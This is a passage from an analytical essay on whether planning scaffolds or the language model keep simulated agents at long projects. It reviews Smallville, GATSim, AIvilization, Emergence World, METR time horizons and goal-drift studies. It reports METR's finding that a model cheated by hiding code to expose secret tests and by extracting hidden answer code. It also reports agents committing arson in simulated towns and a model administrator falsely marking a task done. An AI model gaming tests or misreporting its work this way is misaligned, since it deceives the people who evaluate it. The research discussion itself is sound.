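Smallville's program runs the reaction check when something happens near the agent. Other designers directly set when an agent reconsiders its plan, so they can adjust how closely it follows that plan.

In *From Narrative to Action*, Li, Ji and Liu (2025) set out to generate realistic records of how people move around a city. One call to the model writes a diary for the coming day in the agent's voice, with moods and motives. A second call extracts a list of activities with times and types of place. Whenever the agent finishes an activity, the program draws a random number to determine whether the model reconsiders the next one, which it can then keep or replace. The probability of reconsidering depends on the agent's occupation: 0.2 for retired and unemployed people, 0.3 for factory and clerical workers, 0.5 for students and lecturers, and 0.7 for managers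 and shopkeepers.

With these numbers, agents with the same model and the same plan would differ in how steadily they work. Suppose the plan divides an afternoon's work into four hourly entries, with three boundaries between them. A student like Eddy would get through the afternoon without reconsidering 12.5 percent of the time (0.5³), a factory worker 34 percent and a manager 3 percent. If the plan lists the afternoon as a single entry, nobody reconsiders until it is over. The designers' choices therefore set how many chances an agent has to drop its work, while the model determines what happens at each one. Li and colleagues blur this distinction when they describe the same number both as the chance of rethinking and as the likelihood of deviating from the plan.

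The researchers assigned the numbers from domain knowledge and from patterns in travel diaries kept by residents of Guangzhou. They then compared the simulated population with the same diaries on the order of activities, the number of places visited in a day, the means of transport and how far people ranged. For each measure, they calculated a divergence that is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they do not overlap. The final score is the average of one minus each divergence.

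| Version | Order of activities (divergence) | Places visited (divergence) | Transport (divergence) | Range (divergence) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With rethinking | 0.431 | 0.386 | 0.126 | 0.369 | 0.672 |
| Without rethinking | 0.475 | 0.250 | 0.138 | 0.466 | 0.668 |

Rethinking raised the score by only 0.004, and Li and colleagues do not report how much the score varies between runs, so their description of it as the decisive enhancement is hard to justify. Agents that rethought their plans ordered their activities and ranged over the city more like real people, but they matched the number of places visited much less well. The way the model wrote the plan had a larger effect on the score. Generating the plan directly, without the diary, lowered the score to 0.643, and using a random plan lowered it to 0.552.

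This experiment varied how strictly agents kept to their plans, and the researchers reran the simulation for each setting. However, its outcome measure doesn't track whether individual agents keep to a project. It compares the whole population's activities with survey data, sorted into broad types such as work, shopping and leisure. The score could stay the same even if every agent took up a new project each morning and dropped it at night.

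*GATSim* (Liu, Li and Ma, 2025) lets an agent revise its plan at moments when a traveller would naturally reconsider: while it waits at a junction or a metro stop, at regular intervals during a long activity, and when an activity ends. The model can continue the plan, change a route or a departure time, replace part of the day or start over. Its prompt includes that morning's plan and every revision since, so the model has the text of the plan it is changing, which may not be the case in Smallville.

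Revising an existing plan can preserve an intention. An agent named George Wright has planned a lunchtime trip to the museum, but an unexpected nine-minute wait for the metro on his way to the office gives him a reason to worry about it. The model keeps the trip and only moves its departure to 12:45. A planner that rewrote the day from scratch might have dropped the museum without anyone noticing.

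But frequent revision also makes agents unreliable towards each other, because it gives an agreeable model more chances to say yes to something else. Parents in GATSim agreed on who would collect the children from school, but later in the day one of them revised the plan without consulting the other. Agents were also too responsive to exhibitions and other announced events, whatever their personalities, and they rarely turned down a proposal from family or friends.

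Liu and colleagues tested the quality of individual decisions by having five people play the agent's role in ten situations each. GPT-o1 compared their responses with the system's and judged the agent more realistic in 23 cases and the human in 20, with 7 ties. That difference is well within chance (p = 0.38). The comparison covers one decision at a time, so an agent could do well in it and still keep switching projects over a week.

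### An objective that outlasts the day

In Smallville, a two-week project carries over from one day to the next only if it appears in the summary of the previous day or in the agent's description. Liu and colleagues connected the days more deliberately in GATSim. The model keeps a long-term reflection for each agent and updates it daily to track commitments, unfinished tasks and plans for several days. The next morning's planning prompt includes this text, along with the previous day's plan and a reflection on how it went. If traffic makes an agent miss an errand on Tuesday, the errand can reappear in Wednesday's plan.

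Commuting simulations suggest that text carried over from one day to the next influences agents' behaviour. Seventy agents commuted on a small road network where each stretch held at most two vehicles. On the first Monday, most left home at about 7:20, and only seven got to work on time. By Wednesday, the morning peak had moved earlier.

In another run, the researchers halved the capacity of one road for an hour on a Tuesday morning. The road was back to normal afterwards, but almost no agent used it in the morning peak on Wednesday or Thursday. The agents kept acting on an outdated lesson for two days, but this doesn't show whether they would persist with a piece of work in the same way. None of the three experiments compares agents with and without the overnight record.

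In *AIvilization v0*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further and make the objective a lasting part of the agent. AIvilization is an online society, open to the public since August 2025, in which tens of thousands of agents study, work, trade and manufacture goods. Each agent has a long-term objective, which can come from its user, the platform or its own reflection. The model splits the objective into parallel branches, such as personal development, production, trade and social life, and then splits each branch into sub-tasks.

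In every planning cycle, the model ranks the open sub-tasks against the agent's current health, money and supplies, and expands the best one into concrete actions. Another step merges the actions of the different branches so that they don't compete for the same hour or the same money. The model divides the objective into branches again only when circumstances change substantially. If Eddy lived in AIvilization with his composition as the objective, it would carry over from one day to the next without the model having to choose it again.

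Fan and colleagues compared this planner with two reduced versions. One replaced the parallel branches with a single line of reasoning. The other kept the branches but skipped the sub-tasks and went straight to lists of actions. Each version controlled 80 agents with the same starting conditions, and the researchers gave each agent one of four objectives.

| Objective | Measure | Full planner | No branches | No sub-tasks |
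|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make high-tech goods and stay fit | Net worth | 110,098 | 75,292 | 95,714 |
| | Education score | 20.90 | 6.39 | 4.10 |
| | High-value goods held | 8.33 | 7.88 | 8.05 |
| Build up wealth and education | Net worth | 240,054 | 163,843 | 259,514 |
| | Education score | 125.34 | 103.63 | 158.48 |
| Explore many kinds of action | Different actions tried | 66.01 | 65.43 | 42.06 |
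| Make chips efficiently | Chips made | 6.14 | 6.15 | 5.60 |

The largest difference is in education under the manufacturing objective. A randomly chosen agent from the full version would score higher than one from the version without branches in roughly 88 percent of pairs. Fan and colleagues interpret this as patience, because study takes time now and makes an agent more productive later. That would be a kind of persistence, since the agents had to keep returning to an activity with no immediate reward.

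The other figures are less conclusive. The agents that studied most had barely more high-value goods at the end, so their studying had not yet done much to help them make those goods and could be seen as a distraction. Their net worth was about 14,000 higher than that of agents in the version without sub-tasks, but net worth varied far more than that among agents within the full version (a standard deviation of 76,334).

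When the objective named education and wealth explicitly, the version without sub-tasks did better on both. Fan and colleagues explain that studying in AIvilization has no prerequisites, so dividing it into sub-tasks only adds overhead. For chips, the full planner and the version without branches performed equally well. Elaborate planning seems to help when several aims compete for the same resources, but seems unnecessary for a single clear task. It is hard to tell which case a composition would fit, because it has a single aim but its parts depend on one another.

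All three versions include planning, and the researchers chose the objective in each. The experiment therefore compares ways of planning and can't show what a model would do without a plan. It does show how much work goes into keeping an objective feasible after the model has made its plan.

Before an agent acts, a program called the Action Simulator simulates the planned actions under the rules of the world. If the agent would run out of energy or lack a material, the program first tries a ready-made repair, such as inserting a meal or a purchase. If that fails, it adapts something that worked earlier, and only repeated failure triggers a full new plan. Fan and colleagues examined 10,149 of these episodes and found that the simulator changed 91 to 100 percent of the plans, depending on the objective.

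For the manufacturing objective, the simulator typically made the list of actions about three times as long. It kept 76 percent of the model's original actions and 95 percent of the kinds of productive activity they involved. For the chips, the lists grew more than fivefold and 40 percent of the original actions survived. Agents completed 37 percent of the approved actions before they needed another correction or a new plan. In such a world, keeping to a project means repeatedly replacing the steps while the aim stays the same. Much of that replacement happens outside the main planner, and some of it follows fixed rules that don't need a language model.

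AIvilization also gives a reason to store an agent's objective separately from its description. Each agent has a written profile of its beliefs, values, mood and habits, which the model revises after significant experiences. Fan and colleagues compared versions of these profiles for 13,173 agents. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, consecutive versions had an average similarity of 0.24, and versions four updates apart averaged 0.10. The method compares short strings of letters, so it counts a paraphrase as a change, and the meaning may be far more stable than the wording. Still, Eddy's wish to spend more hours on his composition is recorded only in a text of this kind.

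### When a change of wording moves the result

Removing a planner from a simulation also shortens the prompts the model receives before it chooses an action, and changes their wording and the position of their parts. Any of these changes might affect what an agent does, even if planning itself made no difference.

Ferrara (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, measured how large such side effects can be. In one case study, agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or betray each other. Minor changes to the format of the agents' descriptions and the framing of the instructions shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points in one leading model. The change that caused the 76-point shift moved another model's rate by one point. In the other case study, a simulated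 social network, changing who was connected to whom affected how polarised the agents became.

Ferrara argues that small differences grow because agents react to each other repeatedly, and that researchers should therefore test the robustness of each claim separately for each model. Neither case study involves a day plan, so the 76 points can't be used to estimate how rewording would change Eddy's afternoon. An agent working alone at a keyboard has fewer interactions through which a small change could spread, but agents in Smallville have many. If a slightly different morning prompt leads John to come home at 1:05 instead of 4:56, he can interrupt the composition at its start, and the change may then spread to whoever Eddy meets next.

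Some of the redesign results are more vulnerable to this problem than others. A gain of 0.004 from rethinking could easily come from an accident of wording. The threefold difference in education scores in AIvilization is more reliable, but the three versions ran in one batch, and Fan and colleagues say the natural next step is to repeat the runs with different random starting points.

A convincing rerun of Smallville would therefore need many runs each of the town with the planner, without it, and with the planner's prompts worded differently. If rewording the morning prompt changed Eddy's hours at the keyboard as much as deleting the plan did, researchers could learn very little about planning from the deletion.

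## What happens when the model is changed or works without a day plan

If the planning loop keeps an agent at its project, replacing the language model should make little difference, and removing the day plan should make a large one. If the model is mainly responsible, the opposite should be true.

### Five towns with the same rules

In spring 2026 the company Emergence AI ran five simulated towns that differed only in the model behind their residents (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026, *Emergence World*). Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Each town had ten agents with the same ten roles, more than 40 places, over 120 tools (program functions such as walking somewhere, sending a message or publishing a blog post), and the same rules and starting resources. Runs lasted up to 15 days.

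These agents had no planning loop like Smallville's. Akkil and colleagues describe no step that drafts a morning outline or divides it into hours, and no default that keeps an agent at its current activity. Three tools help with planning by adding an item to a to-do list, checking a calendar, or setting up a daily routine. An agent uses them only if the model calls them, and the standing instructions prioritise acting over organising. The published outline of the prompt has sections for memories, relationships and current activity but none for the to-do list, so an agent that wrote "finish the report" on Monday apparently wouldn't see the entry on Tuesday unless it called a tool.

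Other parts of the scaffold still push agents towards lasting work. Every turn, the prompt restates the agent's role and its long-term aim, called a "north star". Kade, the risk researcher, aims to speed up the city's evolution by taking risks that nobody else will and publishing the results. Agents also lose energy constantly and die if they run out. Recharging costs credits, which agents earn by pitching their recent achievements to each other, and the town's constitution requires a pitch to include something verifiable, such as a blog post or a change to a building. Unlike Eddy, whose survival doesn't depend on finishing his composition, these agents therefore have a strong reason to finish things, although they can also ask for credits or steal them.

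The towns turned out very differently. In this table, the crime counts come from Emergence AI's own report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the other figures come from Akkil and colleagues.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | New constitutional articles | Public posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 249 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 281 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | 360 |
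| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 12 |

The Grok town died out in about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but neglected the actions needed to survive, and all died within seven days.

Emergence AI says it ran each configuration several times and saw the same broad pattern each time, but it doesn't say how many times, and the published figures come from one run per town. Fortune (2026) reported five simulations in all, which matches the number with published results. The exact counts are also uncertain. Akkil and colleagues report 237 explicit violations in the mixed town, not 352, and don't explain the difference. Neither account makes causal claims about the models. The experiment also isn't quite a comparison of makers, because the company picked cheaper models over flagship ones and a version of Grok that doesn't reason before it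 answers. In the adding experiment by Sinha and colleagues, reasoning protected models from being thrown off by their own earlier mistakes.

Even if the pattern is solid, it isn't evidence that the model matters more than the loop. Someone who credits the loop should expect the same result, because without a schedule to follow, agents' behaviour depends on whichever model chooses the next action. To test the loop, Emergence AI would have had to run the same five populations again with a day planner and see whether the towns became more alike.

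The other agents in the town also influenced behavior. Grok-based agents broke the rules in 4.6 percent of their actions when they lived among themselves and in 0.4 percent in the mixed town. Kade, an agent running on Claude, committed no violations in 1,826 actions among other Claude agents and three in 4,122 actions in the mixed town. All three were against an agent named Flora, who had twice burned down Kade's home.

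### Crime, survival and a newcomer who never arrived

Neither crime nor survival measures persistence. A criminal agent may be very persistent. Flora, which ran on Gemini, set fire to three buildings on day 4 of the mixed town and to twelve on day 12. If the fires belonged to one campaign, as Akkil and colleagues describe them, Flora kept at it for more than a week. A peaceful agent, meanwhile, may drop every project it starts. An agent has to stay alive to continue a project, but it may live through all 15 days doing nothing in particular.

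Early death distorts the other columns. The Grok agents had four days to write and the Claude agents fifteen, so dividing the posts by the time available gives a fairer comparison. The Claude town produced about 1.7 posts per agent per day. The Grok town produced about 0.45 if all ten agents lived for the full four days, and somewhat more per living agent if some died sooner. This shrinks the gap from a factor of fourteen to less than four. Post counts also don't distinguish a long investigation from a series of posts on unrelated subjects.

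A few episodes come closer to a project. On day 12 of the mixed town, the agent Lovely, who ran on Claude, published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions. It cited four earlier papers written in the town, including one by Kade, and made four predictions to be scored later. Lovely also laid 47 bricks for a monument to agents who had died. So at least one agent built on work from earlier days without a day plan telling it to.

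It is hard to say how much of this came from the model. The prompt describes scientific exploration as the "richest calling" in the town, and Lovely's role includes preserving shared history, so both the research and the monument follow suggestions the agent received every turn. The earlier papers also stayed in the town, where any agent could read them, so Lovely did not have to remember how far the research had got. Eddy had nothing like this for his composition in Smallville. Still, all the other agents received the same advice about science, and Akkil and colleagues single out the Claude pair for this kind of sustained work.

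In another episode in the mixed town, the agents persisted with a project without checking it against reality. They passed a proposal to create a new resident named Lux, and the town's administrator, also a language model, marked it as implemented. Lux never appeared, but the survivors spent several days preparing for the arrival, writing a welcome protocol and publishing a letter to the newcomer. Their proposals and letters kept the project going from day to day, much as Eddy's timetable would keep him at a broken keyboard.

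Akkil and colleagues score each town on eleven indicators, none of which tracks an agent's projects over time. Their logs record every tool call, so researchers could count how many to-do items agents completed and how often an agent returned to unfinished work after a day away. They could also check whether agents switched to a new approach or a new subject after a failed attempt.

### Long tasks without a schedule

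Outside simulated towns, the best-known measure of how much models can do without a day plan is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result.

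To calculate it, METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt every task several times and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50 percent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is one half. METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, which is always shorter. With b = 1, for instance, it is a quarter of h, so a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about four hours.

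In the original paper, leading models such as o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had added Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. METR warned that the Mythos figure was uncertain because its tasks at the time could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November, METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

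A 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it. METR says agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A long list of short jobs doesn't count as a long task, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault and only makes sense in light of earlier attempts. Success on such a task requires persistence as defined earlier, because the agent has to keep its aim while changing its methods.

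Yet the horizon may reveal less about persistence than it seems to. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest. METR now makes six attempts at each task. If a model simply had an even chance of losing its way on every attempt, all six would agree on about 3 percent of tasks, not on two thirds. Most of GPT-5's failures therefore seem to depend on which task it faced, as they would if it lacked some skill. (A model might also give up on the same hard tasks every time, which these figures can't rule out.)

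The scaffold changes along with the model. During a trial phase, METR chooses a scaffold for each model from a set that includes ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, and adjusts it to remove failures unrelated to ability. In ReAct, the model writes out its reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, most models in the original measurements ran in METR's own scaffold, slightly modified for o1 and o1-preview. Like Smallville, these scaffolds make continuing the task the default, though none of them divides a day into timed entries. They return the model to its work after every action until it submits an answer or runs out of time or tokens.

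People also choose the task and write the instructions, and the model can still see the record of its earlier attempts. So the rise from two hours to sixteen is good evidence that newer models can carry out a long assignment without a timetable, though they still rely on a scaffold.

Critics doubt that the rise carries over to ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google, that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of the research tasks AI can handle in practice. METR itself says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and it found that scores fall substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. Composing music is closer to this messier work, since no program can test whether Eddy's last movement is finished.

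The AI Village, a public project in which AI agents from several companies work side by side on computers, has goals that last one to three weeks. This is much longer than METR's tasks, and it includes the nights and restarts that those tasks mostly avoid. The agents keep notes in memory files, which carry information from one session to the next. If someone deleted an agent's file, a goal set by the organisers would still reach the agent and keep it on its subject, but the agent would lose the record of what it had tried and how far it had got, which it needs to make progress.

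The agents have chosen some of these goals themselves, which is closer to taking up a project than anything in METR's tests. But an agent that picks a goal because the organisers have set aside a week for one is still answering a request. The Village also wasn't built to separate the effect of the models from that of the notes. Separating them would require running two copies of the same agent with the same self-chosen goal and deleting one copy's notes every night.

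### How goals slip

A long task can fail because the agent can't do it or because the agent ends up doing something else. Researchers call the second problem goal drift, which Arike and colleagues (2025) define in their *Technical Report* as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its original instructions. They gave agents a goal, then either exposed them to competing goals or had them pursue a different goal for a while as a means to the first. They compared the agents' later behaviour with a neutral baseline, over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

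All the agents drifted more when the setting put pressure on them or required them to adapt over a long period. When Arike and colleagues varied parts of the set-up to find the cause, they found evidence that agents became more prone to matching patterns in the text as the context grew. This resembles the inertia that Wan and colleagues found in small models. After an agent has worked for a long time on a means to its goal, its context contains a long record of that work and only a short instruction about the goal.

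Suppose each five-minute step of Eddy's day adds 200 tokens to a running record. A context of 100,000 tokens would then hold 500 steps, or about 42 hours of activity. If Eddy worked from his own history, it would reach the lengths in this experiment after three or four waking days, and a composition might take much longer than that.

By 2026 drift under direct pressure had become less of a problem. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models kept to that goal well even under pressure to pursue another. But when they started from a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often continued the drift.

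The second result is more useful for deciding whether the model or the scaffold keeps the agent to its goal. With the same model and the same goal, whether the agent keeps to that goal or abandons it may depend on the record of past actions alone. So how steadily these models kept to a goal depended partly on what the scaffold showed them.

A schedule that the program looks up by the clock avoids this problem. Restating the goal every turn, as Emergence World does with the north star, might offer similar protection with a much simpler program. Researchers could test this with the inherited histories by repeating the instruction about profits before every trade in half of the runs and counting how many agents recover in each half.

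### Training as a source of persistence

Persistence might also come from the model's parameters. Developers now train models extensively by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the task is to repair code, an attempt fails if the model stops at the first error message, and is more likely to pass if the model reads the message, changes the code and runs it again. After training on many such tasks, the model tends to try again on new prompts too, even without an instruction to do so.

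This training works best where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to such training and notes that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. If so, models should persist most on tasks that resemble their training, and the training should help less with a composition that has no agreed end point.

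Training on scores can also make a model persist toward the wrong goal. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its ReAct scaffold and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested there. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon METR calculated depended heavily on how METR treated such runs.

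In these cases, when the direct route was hard, the model found another way to get a passing score, as a persistent agent would. But it kept to the goal of passing, while the instructions called for a solution within the rules. METR adds that the prompts in the scaffold can also affect how often a model cheats, so this behaviour can't be attributed to training alone.

The rise in time horizons also doesn't show how much training contributes to persistence. Newer models usually differ from older ones in size, training text and context window as well as in reinforcement learning, and METR may run them in a different scaffold. A cleaner experiment would run one model in the same scaffold before and after training on long tasks, and count how often each version returned to its task after a failed attempt.

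### Assigned work and chosen work

A model, like a person, can be excellent at finishing assignments and never start anything of its own. METR's tests don't address this gap. The instructions name the task, the environment contains the materials for it, and the run ends when the task does. The agent never has a free afternoon in which it could start on a piece of music or go to the park. Because each task is a single run, the agent also never has to return to it after a night's sleep or a week of other duties.

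Eddy's composition, by contrast, has to be included in a new plan every morning. A model that can debug a system through forty failed repairs might still leave the piece out of Thursday's plan if the prompt doesn't mention it. Skill at long assignments would help Eddy keep composing through the afternoon once someone or something had started him on it.

Choosing a worthwhile project also takes judgment, and models have improved less at that. According to Newsroom America's account of METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems for METR's researchers, and the staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with poor judgment could still take up a project, but it might choose the wrong one or fail to see that an old one deserved more work.

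A fairly simple experiment could test whether agents return to a project unprompted. Researchers would have a group of agents start a report on Monday, then interrupt them with an unrelated assignment. On Wednesday they would give the agents several free hours with no task. The half-written report would be in a folder with a dozen other files, and no prompt or to-do list would mention it. Because a model might continue any unfinished document it finds, researchers would also test a second group that had never worked on the report. They would measure returning by how much more often the first group continued the report than the second.

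The agents in Emergence World had some of this freedom, since they chose how to spend their turns. But their prompts urged them to make progress towards the north star, and their energy supply depended on showing results. So even Lovely's research doesn't show what a model would do with a day free of these pressures.

### What GPT-3.5 needed in 2023

Park and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo in Smallville, and it may have needed the day planner even if a stronger model does not. So if a current model composed just as steadily without a day plan as with one, we still couldn't conclude that the planner was unnecessary in the original study.

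In the following invented example, each figure is the average number of hours that Eddy spends composing between 1:00 and 5:00.

| Model | With a day plan | Without a day plan |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Newer | 3.6 | 3.4 |

If researchers kept the day plan and replaced the older model with the newer one, composing time would rise by only six minutes, and they might conclude that the model hardly matters. Others might conclude that the plan hardly matters, because deleting it from the newer model's setup would reduce composing time by only twelve minutes. Both measurements would be correct, but neither would show that the plan added two hours of composing a day with the older model. Researchers would have to test both models with and without the plan to find that effect.

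None of the results for recent models fills in the top row. Emergence World compares newer models with each other in towns without a day planner, so its results all belong in the bottom right cell. METR's horizons come closer to covering both generations, but when METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it calculated new horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out GPT-3.5 because running it would have required significant changes to the scaffold's tool handling. If the scaffold were rebuilt for GPT-3.5, a comparison with newer models would again mix the effect of the model with that of the scaffold.

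Smallville suits such a comparison better, because Park and colleagues built its scaffold for gpt-3.5-turbo and released the code. Researchers could run a current model in the same program with few changes and remove the day planner for both models. They would need access to the old model, though, and companies withdraw models as they replace them. Akkil and colleagues warn that their 2026 runs can be repeated exactly only if the vendors keep those model versions available. If the 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo is gone, researchers could use a model of similar ability to measure how much a weak model gains from a day plan, but not how much gpt-3.5-turbo itself gained.

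## What happens when a plan is interrupted, blocked or runs out

We learn more about an agent's persistence when the plan alone can't keep a project going than when nothing disturbs the plan. This can happen when a visitor interrupts, an obstacle blocks the way, an entry's time runs out or a new day begins. Park and colleagues ran no experiment on these situations, but their examples touch on all four.

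### After the conversation

When John greets Eddy in the garden, the program generates their conversation line by line until one of them ends it. Park and colleagues describe no separate step for returning the agents to what they were doing. Afterward, the program presumably looks up the current entry in each agent's plan, as it does at every step. If Eddy's reply to his father counted as a reaction, his entry comes from a plan that the model rewrote when the conversation began.

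The rewritten plan directly causes Eddy to return to his composition, but only if the model included the composition in that plan. The model does so because of text in the prompt, such as Eddy's description and perhaps the old outline.

Researchers could test which text brings Eddy back to his composition by interrupting him at 2:00 and varying the prompt used to rewrite his plan. The four versions would include the old outline, the sentences about the composition in his description, both, or neither. If Eddy returned only when the prompt contained the outline, his return would depend on the plan stored by the loop. If he returned even with neither text, the model would be relying on other memories or on the general fact that music students compose.

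The topic of conversation also matters. John asks Eddy about the composition, so the interruption itself adds the project to Eddy's most recent memories. It also comes just before the composition block ends. For both reasons, the paper's example is about as easy as an interruption can be. A neighbour who talked about football for half an hour would be a harder test.

Even in the traffic simulation GATSim, where the model is given the plan it is revising, Liu and colleagues found faults that would hurt a long project. One agent kept chatting with the same person about the same event, despite instructions to avoid repetitive conversations. Other agents scheduled activities for hours that had already passed. A revised plan can therefore include Eddy's composition but leave him no time to work on it.

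Liu and colleagues also used a larger model for the morning plans than for reactions during the day. They found the larger model planned more sensibly and coordinated better, but was slower. This division seems the wrong way round for persistence, because the weaker model decides which parts of the stronger model's plan to keep.

### The occupied bathroom

Agents in Smallville wait outside a bathroom if someone is using it. Isabella remakes her burnt breakfast, and when a user changes the state of her shower to "leaking water", she gathers tools from her living room and tries to fix it.

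Waiting outside the bathroom is the best evidence here that an agent pursues an end, because it makes sense only if the agent still means to go in. Making breakfast again is more ambiguous, since it is both the response to the accident and the original aim. Repairing the shower is different from washing in it, but Park and colleagues do not mention whether Isabella washed after the repair. If she put the tools away and left for work, she reacted sensibly to the leak but forgot why she had gone into the bathroom.

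A single reaction could explain all three cases. Given a burning stove in the middle of breakfast, a model is likely to continue with the familiar story in which someone turns it off and starts again, and one rewritten plan can include both steps. A second or third failure would show more clearly whether the agent is pursuing a goal. A researcher could test this by setting the stove on fire, which takes one typed command, every time Isabella makes breakfast. If she wanted to eat, she would eventually have cereal or go to the cafe, whereas if she were only reacting to each fire, she might keep cooking forever or go to work hungry without looking for another way to eat.

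Sometimes the agents did not recognise an obstacle. The college dorm has a bathroom for one person, but some agents walked in while someone else was inside, because dorm bathrooms usually serve several people. A few agents also entered shops after they had closed at about 5 pm. Park and colleagues suggest describing the room as a "one-person bathroom", so whether an agent waits outside may depend on how the room is described.

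The town's program also let these agents in. A closed shop in Smallville doesn't stop a customer, so the customer never has to try another approach. Agents that only follow a schedule can therefore get by in Smallville, which makes it a poor place to look for persistence.

A blocked goal can also trigger replanning more directly. Ciatto and colleagues work with agents that choose from a library of plans, each with conditions for its use. Traditionally, such an agent fails if no plan fits the situation, but in their design it can call a language model to write one. The new plan may use only actions the agent already has, but it can introduce new subgoals, and the agent can call the model again if it has no plan for one of them. A programmer can also write the call into a plan as an ordinary action.

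Suppose Eddy ran on the design by Ciatto and colleagues, with the goal of sketching a melody and one plan, which applied only if his keyboard worked. If the keyboard broke, no plan would apply, and the program would call the model to find another way to sketch the melody. Eddy would keep his goal in the meantime, as persistence requires. In Smallville, the model is prompted to decide whether a nearby event deserves a response, but the prompt doesn't require the decision to serve Eddy's goal. The design by Ciatto and colleagues has a weakness too. If the keyboard worked and Eddy played for four hours without writing down a bar, the plan would still apply, so the program would not call the model.

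### Five o'clock

When Eddy's composition entry ends at 5:00, his memory stream contains observations that he was working on the piece. They would be much the same whether he had finished the first movement or written nothing. Because the entry ends at a set time without any test of the work, the system doesn't produce the information about his progress that Thursday's plan would need.

In Smallville, the model already updates the state of any object an agent uses. If Eddy's score were one of these objects, the model could change its state from "first theme sketched" to "first theme written out". At 5:00 the program could read that state and, if the piece was unfinished, extend the session or put the work on a list for the next day.

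The weakness of this repair is that the same model would play the composer and judge the composition. Most stories about diligent students have them finish their work on time, so the model might well write "finished" at 4:55 whatever had happened earlier. The model that administered Emergence AI's mixed town made this kind of mistake with Lux, the newcomer who never arrived.

GATSim has a completion test that avoids this problem, but only for the goal of getting every agent home by the end of the day. The simulation program checks where each agent is in the simulated city, so the model can't pass the test by saying that the agent is home. If an agent isn't home, the program moves it there at once and has the model reflect on why the agent failed to complete its journey.

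Liu and colleagues add that agents occasionally leave the trip home out of their plans but typically correct this before the day ends. This is evidence that the model can keep to an aim that the plan omits. But this aim is easy to recover, because almost everyone in the model's training text goes home at night. The training text would give a model no similar basis for inferring that Eddy has a second movement to write.

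### The night before the party

On Thursday morning, the composition can return to Eddy's plan only through the text of the new planning prompt. The Valentine's party shows how uncertain this is. Isabella spent February 13 inviting people to a party from 5 to 7 pm on the 14th, so when a guest accepted on the 13th, the invitation had to get into the plan that the model drafted at midnight. The summary of the previous day in Eddy's sample prompt lists broad activities such as getting ready for bed, and a list like that could easily omit a short chat at a cafe counter.

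Five of the twelve agents invited to the party came. Of the seven who didn't, three cited conflicts, and four said they were interested but had not planned to come. Stated interest probably has very little effect on attendance unless the party is also in the agent's plan. An interview question about the party puts it into the prompt, so the model can write an enthusiastic answer. But at 5:00 on the 14th, the program looks up the plan, and if the plan doesn't mention the party, the agent's enthusiasm has no effect on where it goes.

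This reading would be stronger if Park and colleagues had reported how many of the five guests who came had the party in their morning plans. A guest without the party in its plan could have passed the cafe, noticed the party and joined it through the reaction check. If several guests arrived that way, a plan entry would matter less than the four absences suggest.

The absences also have other possible explanations. For example, the four agents may have expressed interest only to be polite, since an overly agreeable model will express interest in almost any party. In that case, they never intended to go, and the missing plan entry is not why they stayed away.

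Another possible explanation is that the scaffold failed to retrieve the invitation. Retrieval failed when Tom was interviewed about the party, and also when Rajiv said he hadn't been following the election too closely, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy.

The importance ratings may have contributed to such failures. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (Gao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents built on Smallville's design as they hosted and attended social events. Eight software engineers steered two or three agents in each of 30 events. For each plan, action, line of dialogue or rating these agents needed, GPT-4o wrote three candidates, and an engineer chose one or wrote a better one. GPT-4o also ranked its own candidates.

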